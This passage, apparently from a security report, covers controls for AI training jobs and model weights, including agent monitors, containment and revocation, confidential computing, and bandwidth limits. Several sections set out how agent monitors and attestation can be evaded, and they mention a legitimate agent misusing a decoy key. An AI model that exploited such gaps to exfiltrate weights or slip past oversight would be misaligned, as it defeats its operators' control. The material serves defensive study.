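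The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. The monitor can add more overhead. In stress tests that repeated one system call continuously, opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28% longer. Real jobs spend most of their time on other things, and in simulated workloads the slowdown ranged from 0.33% for heavy computation to 3.87% for heavy reading and writing. A training job would probably be near the lower figure, unless its data loader was already barely supplying data fast enough.

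The half-second delay mostly reflects how Li and colleagues scheduled the attacks. Each attack began midway through a reporting interval, so the next report arrived half an interval later:

| Reporting interval | Median detection delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

With one-second reports, an attack that began just after a report would go unnoticed for almost a second. Detection is still fast, but all four attacks sent out some data before AEGIS detected them. The median amounts were between 50 and 519 bytes, which is tiny compared with a model's weights but enough for a password or an access key.

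A check in the kernel would refuse a forbidden call before the data left. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) recommends this approach because a monitor outside the kernel can act too late or examine arguments that later change. *ActPlane* (2026) also enforces rules through eBPF, and gives the agent feedback so it can comply. In 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%.

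However, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that monitoring at the kernel shows that a program opened a file or connected to an address, but not what the user asked for. AEGIS's profile supplies some of that context in advance. But if the profile lets an agent read a dataset and send 50 megabytes a day to a language model, an attacker can send 50 megabytes of the dataset a day without breaking any rule.

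### What the AEGIS results can support

As with Shajari's tests of ACCA, the system's developers also wrote the attacks. Repeating a scripted attack three times mainly shows that the software behaves consistently. Li and colleagues also built the simpler defences used for comparison, which a specialist might have configured better. The direct measurements come from one machine with 256 processor cores, and the results for up to 500 agents come from simulation.

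The absence of false alarms among the 42 harmless actions is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the actions were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be almost 7%. But they came from only six workflows, and if each workflow counts as one trial, the limit rises to 39%.

A large training job needs a far lower false-alarm rate. With eight GPUs in each machine, the fine-tuning job occupies 512 machines, which would send about 929 million reports in 21 days. If one report in 100 million wrongly caused AEGIS to end the job, that would happen about nine times.

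The results also depend heavily on the profile. In simulated tests by Li and colleagues, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and a minimal policy that only listed file paths caught no attacks. One of the four checks looks for known patterns of malicious instructions. AEGIS leaves this check off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the attack through a compromised tool.

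Monitoring the six system calls would also miss some activity in training jobs. Many data loaders map a file into memory and can then read it without further "read" calls, so the monitor would record the file being opened but not the amount of data read. The specialised links between GPUs bypass most of the operating system, so AEGIS would capture little of the traffic on them. Workers also share files constantly, and a profile would have to permit that sharing without hiding a coordinated theft.

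### From detection to a stopped process

Li and colleagues timed detection but report no measurements of how long Slurm took to throttle an agent, revoke its file access, suspend its job or end it. They acknowledge that the containment path adds to the exposure.

*CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) measured how long containment took to complete on a different system. A direct kill signal ended a small test process in about 9 milliseconds. A forced eviction by Kubernetes, the cluster-management system, took about 2.1 seconds to clear the workload from memory. A workload that did not exit after an initial shutdown request from Kubernetes lasted about 30 seconds.

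These figures can be combined with AEGIS's one-second reports to give a rough idea of the exposure. The last column assumes that an attacker is copying data out at 10 gigabits per second, and the totals leave out the time between the verifier's decision and the start of the stop:

| How the system stops the job | Detection, worst case | Stopping | Data copied out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct kill | 1 s | 0.009 s | 1.3 GB |
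| Forced eviction | 1 s | 2.1 s | 3.9 GB |
| Shutdown request, ignored | 1 s | 30 s | 39 GB |

If the shutdown request were ignored, the thief would get about a fifth of a 200-gigabyte model. An operator who relies on AEGIS's half-second figure could therefore badly underestimate the loss.

Killing a process also destroys the evidence in its memory. Srinivasan and Paramadilok planted evidence in a container's memory, and when they started a memory capture and a kill at the same moment, they lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials. When the system waited for the capture to finish before killing the container, it saved the evidence in all 1,000, and containment took 0.14 seconds longer. But their test workloads held at most 8 gigabytes in memory, and a machine in a training job can hold a hundred times as much.

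### Permission that expires on every worker

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, tested a system called Enclawed that supervises every worker in a parallel job. Metere's company, also called Enclawed, makes the system and the hardware security device that goes with it, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The design gives each worker a lease, a permission that lapses within seconds unless the system renews it:

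1. A supervisor program runs beside each worker and regularly sends a signed message. The signing key stays inside the hardware device.
2. A group of coordinators checks the message and, if enough of them agree, grants a new lease.
3. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second. If the lease has lapsed, it pauses the worker, and it resumes the worker when a new lease arrives.
4. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the worker.

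Metere ran a molecular simulation with 16 workers and disabled two of the four coordinators, which left too few to grant leases. All 16 workers paused 3.2 seconds later. They resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators came back, and the job finished normally. The pause lasted about 12 seconds, which would waste roughly 14 GPU-hours on 4,096 GPUs.

In the tampering test, Metere deleted a file that stood in for one worker's security device. The supervisor killed that worker 54 milliseconds later, and the job then aborted because the other 15 workers could not continue without it. When Metere detached the real device, the first worker died after 293 milliseconds, although an earlier run took 1.2 seconds.

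These measurements cover completed containment, so they are more useful than a detection time alone. Supervision added about three seconds to start-up but did not measurably slow the simulation. However, everything ran on one machine, and an attacker who controls the job's user account can stop the supervisor.

An early version also had a bug in which the supervisors stopped but 15 of the workers they were supposed to control kept running. A lab testing its own stop command should check that the processes have ended and not rely on the scheduler reporting success.

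Experiments on other prototypes measured how quickly a service starts refusing requests. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that checks an agent's authority before it changes cloud infrastructure. The broker checked for revocation updates every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. As with AEGIS, the average is about half the checking interval. In all 1,000 test cases where the broker lost contact with the revocation service, it refused requests once its stored information had expired.

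In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered agents a fake key and revoked the access of any agent that tried to use it. In one run, it caught three attacking agents on their first use of the key and refused their next 58 requests, while other agents kept their access. The attacking agents first used the key between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it, a delay that reflects their behaviour more than the speed of revocation.

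A decoy should produce few false alarms because no legitimate task needs it. In another run, however, a legitimate agent found the decoy and used it, even though the correct key was in its instructions, and lost its access. The attackers in the first run sent all 90 export requests to an address that did not exist, so the defence was only partly responsible for stopping the theft.

### Checks between rounds of training

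In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy locally and sends its changes to a central server, which combines them and starts another round. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) presents FLA³, a system that checks every hospital's permission again before each combination:

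```
include hospital h in this round
IF    the study's approval has not expired
AND   h's membership has not expired
AND   h's role allows training
OTHERWISE leave h out
```

If any of this information is missing, FLA³ excludes the hospital. This resembles the licence withdrawal on day 9. A hospital whose approval ends during one round cannot contribute to the next, and the others can continue without it. However, the model still contains what it learned from that hospital in earlier rounds, and the server's refusal does not stop the hospital from computing on its own machines.

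The policy engine gave the expected answer in all 47 test cases, including 19 attempts to bypass the rules with missing or malformed information. The tests did not measure how long it takes to remove a hospital from a live training run, and the medical results came from a simulated federation of 25 blood-donation centres. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) reports a later deployment of FLA³ with the same rule of denying anything a policy does not explicitly allow.

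Checks can also be much further apart. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes rented GPU machines that prove roughly every 72 minutes that they are still running in a protected mode. This is much better than checking only at start-up. But if a machine left that mode just after one check, a job on 4,096 GPUs could use about 4,900 GPU-hours before the next.

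### Why stopping one worker stops the rest

Large training jobs are usually synchronous. Each worker processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The workers then combine their results, and none can start the next step until this is done. Many jobs also split the model itself across GPUs, so a missing worker may hold part of the model that the others need. If one worker stops, the others wait. The communication software usually times out after a set period, and the job fails.

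Hardware faults regularly interrupt large training jobs. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the fine-tuning job would fail about 41 times in 21 days even without a security system. A lab that trains at this scale must therefore already know how to restart a job, and it can use the same procedure after a security stop.

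If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average. With a 20-minute restart, the cost is:

```
repeated work:  4,096 GPUs × 15 min  =  1,024 GPU-hours
restart:        4,096 GPUs × 20 min  ≈  1,365 GPU-hours
total:                               ≈  2,400 GPU-hours
```

*Checkmate* (2025) puts repeated work at 4,096 GPU-hours per failure on about 16,000 GPUs with the same 30 minutes between checkpoints, which matches this method. The restart time is less certain. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where setting up communication between 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes), and loading data and checkpoints takes several minutes more. Smaller jobs can restart in two or three minutes.

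One stop wastes about 0.12% of the fine-tuning job's total computing time, so a lab can tolerate an occasional false alarm. Thirty stops, as in the earlier example of a risk score checked every minute, would waste about 3.5%. The waste also grows quickly when checkpoints are further apart. If the job saves every four hours, as in earlier examples, the average stop wastes about 9,600 GPU-hours.

A deliberate stop loses much less training when it comes just after a checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied a training project on 504 GPUs and found that abnormal stops lost 0.98 hours of training on average, while stops that operators made just after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes. A lab can usually wait for the next checkpoint when the engineer who owns a job leaves, but it should not wait if someone is copying the weights.

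A lab may also be able to replace a single machine while the rest of the job stays loaded, as *PHOENIX* (2026) does. In tests with 64 machines, training resumed in about 30 seconds, compared with 150 seconds plus repeated work for an ordinary restart. At that speed, a swap on 4,096 GPUs would take about 34 GPU-hours. However, the method is meant for broken hardware. A hijacked worker may already have altered the shared weights, in which case the lab has to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack.

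### Pausing, restricting or ending a job

The table compares what each response would cost if the alarm turned out to be false:

| Response | What an attacker can still do | Cost of a false alarm on 4,096 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections to unknown servers | Misuse data and services inside the cluster | Almost nothing, if the job does not need them |
| Slow one worker to half speed | Almost everything, more slowly | Up to 2,048 GPU-hours for each hour |
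| Pause every worker for 10 minutes | Use credentials copied earlier | About 680 GPU-hours |
| Save a checkpoint, then end the job | Use copied credentials until the lab revokes them | About 1,400 GPU-hours, plus the save |
| End the job at once | Use copied credentials until the lab revokes them | About 2,400 GPU-hours |

AEGIS uses throttling, which limits processor time, as its mildest response. This suits an independent agent but not a synchronous training job. If throttling slows one worker, the other 4,095 have to wait. It also does little to stop the theft of a short password. Blocking transfers to unknown servers, the automatic response suggested earlier, is a better first step for training.

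AEGIS's next step is to revoke file access, which is supposed to leave the job running. The job can often keep reading files it already has open, but it may crash when it is refused access to the next one. The lab then has to do a full restart.

A pause keeps the job's memory intact and is easy to reverse. For a false alarm, it wastes less computing time than ending the job immediately if the investigation takes less than about 35 minutes. After that, it makes more sense to save a checkpoint, end the job and give the GPUs to somebody else. Metere's workers survived their pause, but Metere warns that some communication software treats a paused worker as a failed one. A lab should test this on its own cluster, because a pause that triggers a time-out is as disruptive as a crash.

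Pausing a job before revoking its credentials also lets the lab copy its memory before malicious software can wipe it. If the job were still running, the software could detect that a service had refused its token and respond by wiping the memory. In Srinivasan and Paramadilok's tests, a workload could do this in about 3 milliseconds, while capturing its memory took about 65. A paused job cannot react, but the lab should still revoke its credentials within seconds, since a thief may be using copies of them elsewhere.

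Ending a job does not necessarily end everything it started. An agent may have left messages in a queue, scheduled other jobs or passed credentials to another agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested this with an action that an agent had scheduled before it was shut down. Cancelling only the task did not stop the action, and neither did only withdrawing the authorisation at its source. The action failed once the service carrying it out also refused anything that relied on the old authorisation. The study ran only 17 tests, in a simulated setting. A similar problem can arise in training, where many clusters restart failed jobs automatically, so a lab that kills a hijacked job may find it running again a few minutes later.

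*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a single rehearsed action that revokes an agent's identity, shuts down its processes, blocks its network access and cancels its open sessions. In that design, revoking the identity is enough to stop an agent even if its process keeps running, because everything it can do goes through a gateway that checks its identity. A training job does most of its work without such checks, so the lab would also have to stop the job's processes.

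## Controlling access to model weights in inference services and repositories

Stopping a workload ends its use of a permission, but does not recover anything already copied. Suppose an engineer downloads model weights and leaves the organisation two days later. The repository can refuse every later request, but the engineer still has a working copy of the model.

Rechecking authorisation protects model weights only while the user still needs something from the owner, such as the weight file, the key that decrypts it or an answer from the model. A lab can take back GPUs or refuse the next portion of a dataset, but it cannot take back weights that someone has already copied and can decrypt. Most of the controls below therefore try to prevent or slow the first copy.

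*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) tries to make a copied model less useful by using a small set of its most influential weights as an access key. Without the key, the model loses much of its value. However, the scheme assumes that attackers can't reach the key's storage, and the paper doesn't explain how to revoke a key if they do.

### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. In the design that NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes, weights stay encrypted everywhere outside this area. A lab could re-check access at these points:

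| Where the weights are | Who can read them | When the lab can re-check access |
|---|---|---|
| Repository or storage | Nobody without the key | At each download |
| On the way into the protected machine | Nobody without the key | When the machine asks for the key |
| Protected CPU and GPU memory | The inference software | Only if that software asks again, or somebody stops the machine |
| Temporary files inside the protected machine | The inference software | As above; the machine deletes them at shutdown |

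Callers never receive the weights, only answers, and the lab can check their permission at every request.

### How a machine earns the key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe similar procedures for releasing the key. Combined and slightly simplified, they work like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with a policy that lists the approved hardware, firmware and software.
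2. The operator starts the inference service in a confidential virtual machine. The hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The service asks for the key, and a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The CPU and GPU produce signed reports containing the fingerprints and the nonce. The service adds a temporary public key that it has just created.
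5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the approved list. It rejects an old report, because the nonce would be wrong.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that virtual machine can open it.
7. The service decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

NVIDIA's procedure ends there, so the check happens only at launch. To make it continuous, the owner can lease the key for, say, one hour and require the service to repeat steps 3 to 5 before the lease expires.

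Software has to enforce the lease, because a decryption key does not expire on its own. If the owner refuses to renew the lease, a program inside the protected machine has to erase both the key and the decrypted weights. Before releasing the key, the owner can use the fingerprint to check that the approved software contains this program.

### What happens to a model that is already loaded

Without such a program, refusing renewal does not affect a loaded model until the service restarts. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model's owner disables a key and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". None of the listed tests covers disabling a key while the model is already running.

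Revocation can be slow and confusing when copies of a model need the key only at startup. Suppose an inference service runs 20 copies, and each restarts once a week for maintenance. After the owner disables the key, the copies fail one by one as they restart, and the last may continue for almost seven days. With a one-hour lease and software that enforces it, all 20 would stop within an hour.

The operator who runs the infrastructure can also stop or restart the protected environment from outside, as Cohere's *Security Model* notes for an encrypted model service. This helps if the owner trusts the operator. An owner who suspects the operator needs the lease, because an operator who cuts the machine off from the key service also prevents the lease from being renewed.

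The same property makes outages more serious. NVIDIA expects workloads to fail closed when the key service is unavailable. In a launch-only design, this affects only new copies of the model. With one-hour leases, an outage of an hour would stop every copy. If copies renewed their leases halfway through, as with access tokens, they would always have at least 30 minutes left when an outage began.

Restarting also takes longer on confidential hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured CPU-to-GPU transfers in one test at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading a 150-gigabyte model onto one GPU takes 43 seconds instead of 3. In another test, confidential mode reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would load the same model in about 15 seconds. Either delay seems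 tolerable if a false alarm only occasionally forces a restart.

Revoking a whole model may also remove more than necessary. If the fine-tuning job mixes a licensed dataset into all of a model's weights, the lab can't remove that dataset's influence by disabling a key when the licence ends on day 9. Cai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, keep each data provider's contribution in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The main model runs on an ordinary GPU, and each adapter runs in its own protected environment on the CPU. The operator can revoke a provider's contribution by destroying that environment, without affecting the main model. Cai and colleagues argue that current GPU protection can't do this because it treats the whole GPU as one trusted area. They tested the design on GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter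 Llama model, so its speed with much larger models is uncertain.

### Who controls the key service

Moving the secret from the weights to a key makes the key service an obvious target. Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and often supports attestation already | An attacker with an administrator's account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
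| A machine that the model's owner runs | The cloud administrator cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build it securely and check attestation correctly |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves the protected environment | Hard to build, particularly without permanent storage |

The cloud option fails if an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker can then find the encrypted weights in storage, add their own account to the key policy and request decryption.

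For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to load the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key, but it conflicts with short leases, since an offline service cannot renew them. A lab could instead use one service that holds the key and stays offline most of the time, and a second that stays online and only signs messages confirming that a loaded model may continue running. An attacker who took over the online service could keep a revoked model running but could not decrypt a new copy.

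A firmware or driver update changes the fingerprints, so NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires operators to update the approved values before releasing production keys to the changed system. If they forget, a correctly patched machine can't load its model. When the lab learns of a flaw in the old firmware, it also has to remove the old values, or the key service will keep releasing keys to unpatched machines.

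### What confidential GPU computing costs

In published measurements, confidential computing reduces a system's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100. Asad and Grunseid used up to eight newer B200 GPUs and ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine.

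| Hardware and workload | Model size | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100, inference | 7 billion weights | 15% less throughput |
| 1 H100, inference | 30 billion | 17% less throughput |
| 1 B200, inference, unmodified software | 8 billion | 34–39% less throughput |
| 1 B200, inference, patched software | 72 billion | Typically about 1% less; 6.5% in the worst case |
| 4 B200s, inference, long answers | 229 billion | 1.5% less throughput |
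| 8 B200s, inference, long answers | 229 billion | About 3% less throughput |
| 8 B200s, inference, short answers | 229 billion | 14% less throughput |
| 8 B200s, training | 41 billion | Each step takes 13% longer |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential throughput. The table divides by the unprotected throughput so that the figures from both studies use the same baseline. On the H100, the delay before the first word of an answer also rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one.

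Model size explains little of the variation in the table. GPU calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid trace most of the slowdown to communication. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. One common inference program sent work about 185 times per step of text generation, adding more than two milliseconds to each step. Engineers can remove most of the slowdown on one GPU by bundling these pieces of work and overlapping data transfers with computation.

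Systems with several GPUs also encrypt the links between them, which adds overhead that software can't remove. This overhead is highest when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. They exchange much more data when processing a long prompt than when generating each word of the answer, so the overhead is relatively high for short answers to long prompts.

An operator should also test a service near its full load. On the H100, the protected 30-billion-parameter model reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. Without protection, it reached 1.01 requests per second with 40 in progress. Wang and colleagues suggest 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar systems.

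If the fine-tuning job's steps took 13% longer, the 21-day run would need almost three more days and about 268,000 more GPU-hours. The real figure could be higher, because the measurement covers one machine and the job spans 512. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data has to pass through the CPU, but they did not measure training across machines. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, and their best results depend on patches that standard inference software did not yet include.

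Confidential mode can also interfere with other defences. It disables detailed GPU profiling so that the profiler cannot leak protected data, and in NVIDIA's tests an ordinary attempt to copy the machine's memory is supposed to fail. Based on the CUSTOS experiments, labs are advised to preserve evidence before killing a hijacked service. In confidential mode, a lab would need an approved way to do this from inside the protected machine.

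### Attacks on the hardware's guarantees

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the server's memory traffic and recover the secret it uses to sign attestation reports. With that secret, they ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation check.

Checking more often does not help against this attack, because an attacker with the signing secret can answer every new nonce correctly. An hourly lease would renew as normal, and the key service would release the model key to the attacker's machine, which could then save the weights to an ordinary disk.

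AMD and Intel do not plan to fix the weakness that lets attackers compromise trusted execution environments by interposing on the DDR5 memory bus. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls physical attacks out of scope, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a processor is in a secure building, or releasing secrets only to individual processors on an approved list. A lab that runs its own guarded data centre faces much less risk from physical attacks than one that sends encrypted weights to machines it has never seen.

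*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. But RAND also requires the protected environment to resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their threat models, so a lab using their processors must also rely on guards, locks and staff checks to meet the requirement.

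Other attacks may not require physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites 2026 research on extracting a root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using only software. Attackers might also learn something from the timing or pattern of memory accesses. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that language models access memory in a predictable sequence when generating text, and that researchers have not systematically studied what this reveals inside protected hardware.

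The approved software itself can also leak the weights. Attestation confirms which program the machine is running, but that program has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever builds it could add a way to send them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties inspect the source code, and building the program so that each party can reproduce the same binary.

### The caller's permission and the service's permission

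An inference service needs permission to hold the weights, and each caller needs permission to use the service. A lab should be able to withdraw each permission separately. If a customer's contract ends, the gateway can refuse that customer's next request while the model keeps serving everyone else. If the service is compromised, refusing individual callers does not help, because the attacker may already have access to the loaded weights.

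The caller's permission is much easier to re-check, because every request passes through the gateway. The main difficulty is work that continues after the check. Many services stream answers a few words at a time. In one of Asad and Grunseid's confidential tests, the system produced about 2,450 tokens (short pieces of text) per second across 32 simultaneous requests, or roughly 77 for each. A 30,000-token answer would take about six and a half minutes at that speed. If the gateway checks only at the start, a caller who loses permission after ten seconds still receives the rest of the answer.

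The gateway could recheck permission every 256 tokens and close the stream if permission has ended. This would limit output after permission ends to about three seconds' worth and require fewer than ten checks per second across the whole system. Agents often keep a connection open for hours while they call tools, so the gateway should also check before each tool call. Closing the stream should also cancel the inference request, or the GPU will keep generating an answer that nobody can receive.

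Documents are harder to take back. Many services search an organisation's files for relevant material and add it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose Alice has a long conversation with such a service:

1. At 10:00 she asks about a planned merger. The service checks that she may read a confidential memo and adds it to the conversation.
2. At 10:05 the memo's owner removes her from the access list.
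3. At 10:06 she asks a follow-up question. The memo is already in the conversation, so the service doesn't retrieve it again and makes no new check.
4. The model answers from a document that Alice may no longer read.

To prevent this, the service could record which documents are in each conversation and check all of them before every turn. If the check on the memo fails, the service has to either start a new conversation or delete the memo along with the model's earlier answers, which may quote or summarise it. Alice may still remember what she read before 10:05 or have saved a copy.

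To avoid processing the same text twice, inference software stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and may reuse them when another request begins with the same text. These results are another copy of the memo's content and may remain after the memo is deleted from the visible conversation. The service should label each cache entry with the documents it came from, and discard the entry or refuse to use it when the caller lacks permission for any of them. A version number like Zanzibar's consistency token could prevent the service from relying on an old access list during this check.

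Sharing a cache between customers is riskier than sharing one within a single conversation. Giving each customer a separate cache is simpler and safer, although the GPUs then have to process common text more than once.

An authorised caller who sends enough questions may also be able to use the model's answers to train an imitation, a threat usually called model extraction. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* recommends rate limits and detection of unusual activity at the inference service. These controls restrict how much a caller can collect, but they are not very good at distinguishing extraction from heavy legitimate use.

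### Slowing down a large copy

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model returns, so a lab can limit how fast data leaves the network that holds the weights and still serve those answers. In its report, RAND lists physical limits on outbound bandwidth among the measures it considers necessary against the most capable states. Anthropic announced what it described as preliminary outbound limits in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections.

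The time to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For a 1 TB weight file:

```
size:            1 TB = 8,000,000 megabits
at 1 Gb/s:       8,000,000 / 1,000  =   8,000 s  ≈ 2 h 13 min
at 10 Mb/s:      8,000,000 / 10     = 800,000 s  ≈ 9 days 6 h
```

Neither limit matters much if a detector notices the theft within a second, but the limits are useful when the detector misses it and somebody finds it later. If the theft were discovered after 18 hours, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second would have 8% of the file, while one with a gigabit connection would have finished long before. The security firm Mandiant reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 took a median of 11 days to find, by which time even the slower transfer would be complete. Making the transfer last 11 days would require a limit of about 8.4 megabits per second.

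A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the slower transfer from about nine days to just over two. The limit also has to cover total traffic leaving the network. If each of 100 servers may send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls them all can copy a different part of the full-size model from each and finish in 2 hours 13 minutes.

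The limit must be high enough for legitimate traffic. The 229-billion-weight model in Asad and Grunseid's tests produced up to about 5,700 tokens per second in confidential mode. At four bytes per token, the text alone needs less than 0.2 megabits per second. But sending each token in its own 200-byte message takes about 9 megabits per second, which nearly fills a 10-megabit limit. Sending several tokens in each message would let the lab set a much tighter limit. A service that produces video would need far more bandwidth, so this defence suits text models best.

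### Requiring a second person

Labs do sometimes need to move a whole model quickly, for instance to a new data centre. Two-person approval lets them make an exception without trusting one administrator. Anthropic included two-party authorisation for access to model weights in the same May 2025 announcement. A transfer could work like this:

1. An engineer asks to send one named set of weights to one named destination.
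2. The system works out the size and destination from its own records and shows them to a second person.
3. The second person approves the request from a separate account and device.
4. The system raises the outbound limit to 10 gigabits per second for that destination only. The transfer of 1 TB takes a little over 13 minutes.
5. The exception expires after 20 minutes, and the system logs both names.

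The second step matters because an approver who sees only the engineer's description may approve something that doesn't match it. The AI approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested had this weakness, and a tired human could probably make the same mistake.

The two-person rule also has to cover changes to the controls. If one administrator can raise the bandwidth limit, edit the key service's policy or add an approver, that person can take the weights without anyone else's agreement. Requiring two people for those changes would block the policy edit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, unless the attacker had taken over two accounts.

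Two-person approval is slow, so it would be a poor way to authorise every read by an inference service. It suits rare actions with permanent consequences, but it doesn't stop two insiders who work together.

### Tokens and gated models in repositories

Repositories raise a different problem because their purpose is to give out copies. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, lets users create scoped access tokens, which allow software to perform only chosen actions on chosen repositories. The fine-tuning job could have a token that writes checkpoints to one repository, and an inference service could have one that only reads the finished model. An attacker who stole the inference service's token could copy that model but couldn't use the token to replace it or reach any others.

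A broad token is much more dangerous than a narrow one, and people often leave tokens in public code by mistake. In late 2023 the security firm Lasso found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens on Hugging Face and GitHub, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations. Some had write access, so a thief could have altered models that other people download. The count is old and gives little indication of how many tokens are exposed today. Revoking a leaked token stops further use, but the owner also has to check what anyone downloaded or changed with it while it was exposed.

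Publishers can also gate a model, requiring users to accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading it. The publisher can withdraw approval later, but this blocks only new downloads. Gating relies on the user's account, so anybody with an approved user's token may be able to download the model.

### Who published the model, and has anyone changed it?

Access rules in a repository protect the publisher's files, but people who download those files also need protection. A model repository can contain programs as well as weights, and files in some older weight formats can run code when loaded. In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. By April 2025 another firm, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million repositories there and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. Both counts are out of date, and they measure different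 things, since a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious.

Publisher verification confirms that an account belongs to the organisation it names. This helps users who check for it, but someone who steals a verified account's token can still publish a malicious file from that account.

Model signing covers that case better. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of each file, lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the user's software calculates the fingerprints again and compares them with the signed list. If an attacker has changed even one weight, the check fails. The software also has to confirm who signed the manifest, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key.

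A model's signature stays mathematically valid even if the publisher later discovers a backdoor and withdraws the model, just as an access token that nobody re-checks keeps working after access should have ended. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists static signing without continuous validation as a common failure. An inference service should therefore check a current list of withdrawn models each time it loads a model, and preferably at regular intervals afterwards.

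### The fake OpenAI repository

An attack in May 2026 avoided most of these controls. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description was almost identical to the real one and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

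The loader first printed fake training output. It then called a function that was named as if it verified the files' integrity, but that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and saved credentials for other services. The command failed silently on Linux and macOS, so the malware would not have run on a typical Linux training cluster, but it could have run on an engineer's Windows laptop.

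The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before the site disabled access. HiddenLayer, a security company that reported the repository to Hugging Face, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown, and HiddenLayer does not say exactly when Hugging Face disabled access.

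The campaign may also have lasted longer than eighteen hours. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, which another account had uploaded on 24 April, 13 days before the report. They contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. Because the harmful command was on another site, the attackers could change it without changing the repository, and a scan of the uploaded files would not have shown what the loader would later run.

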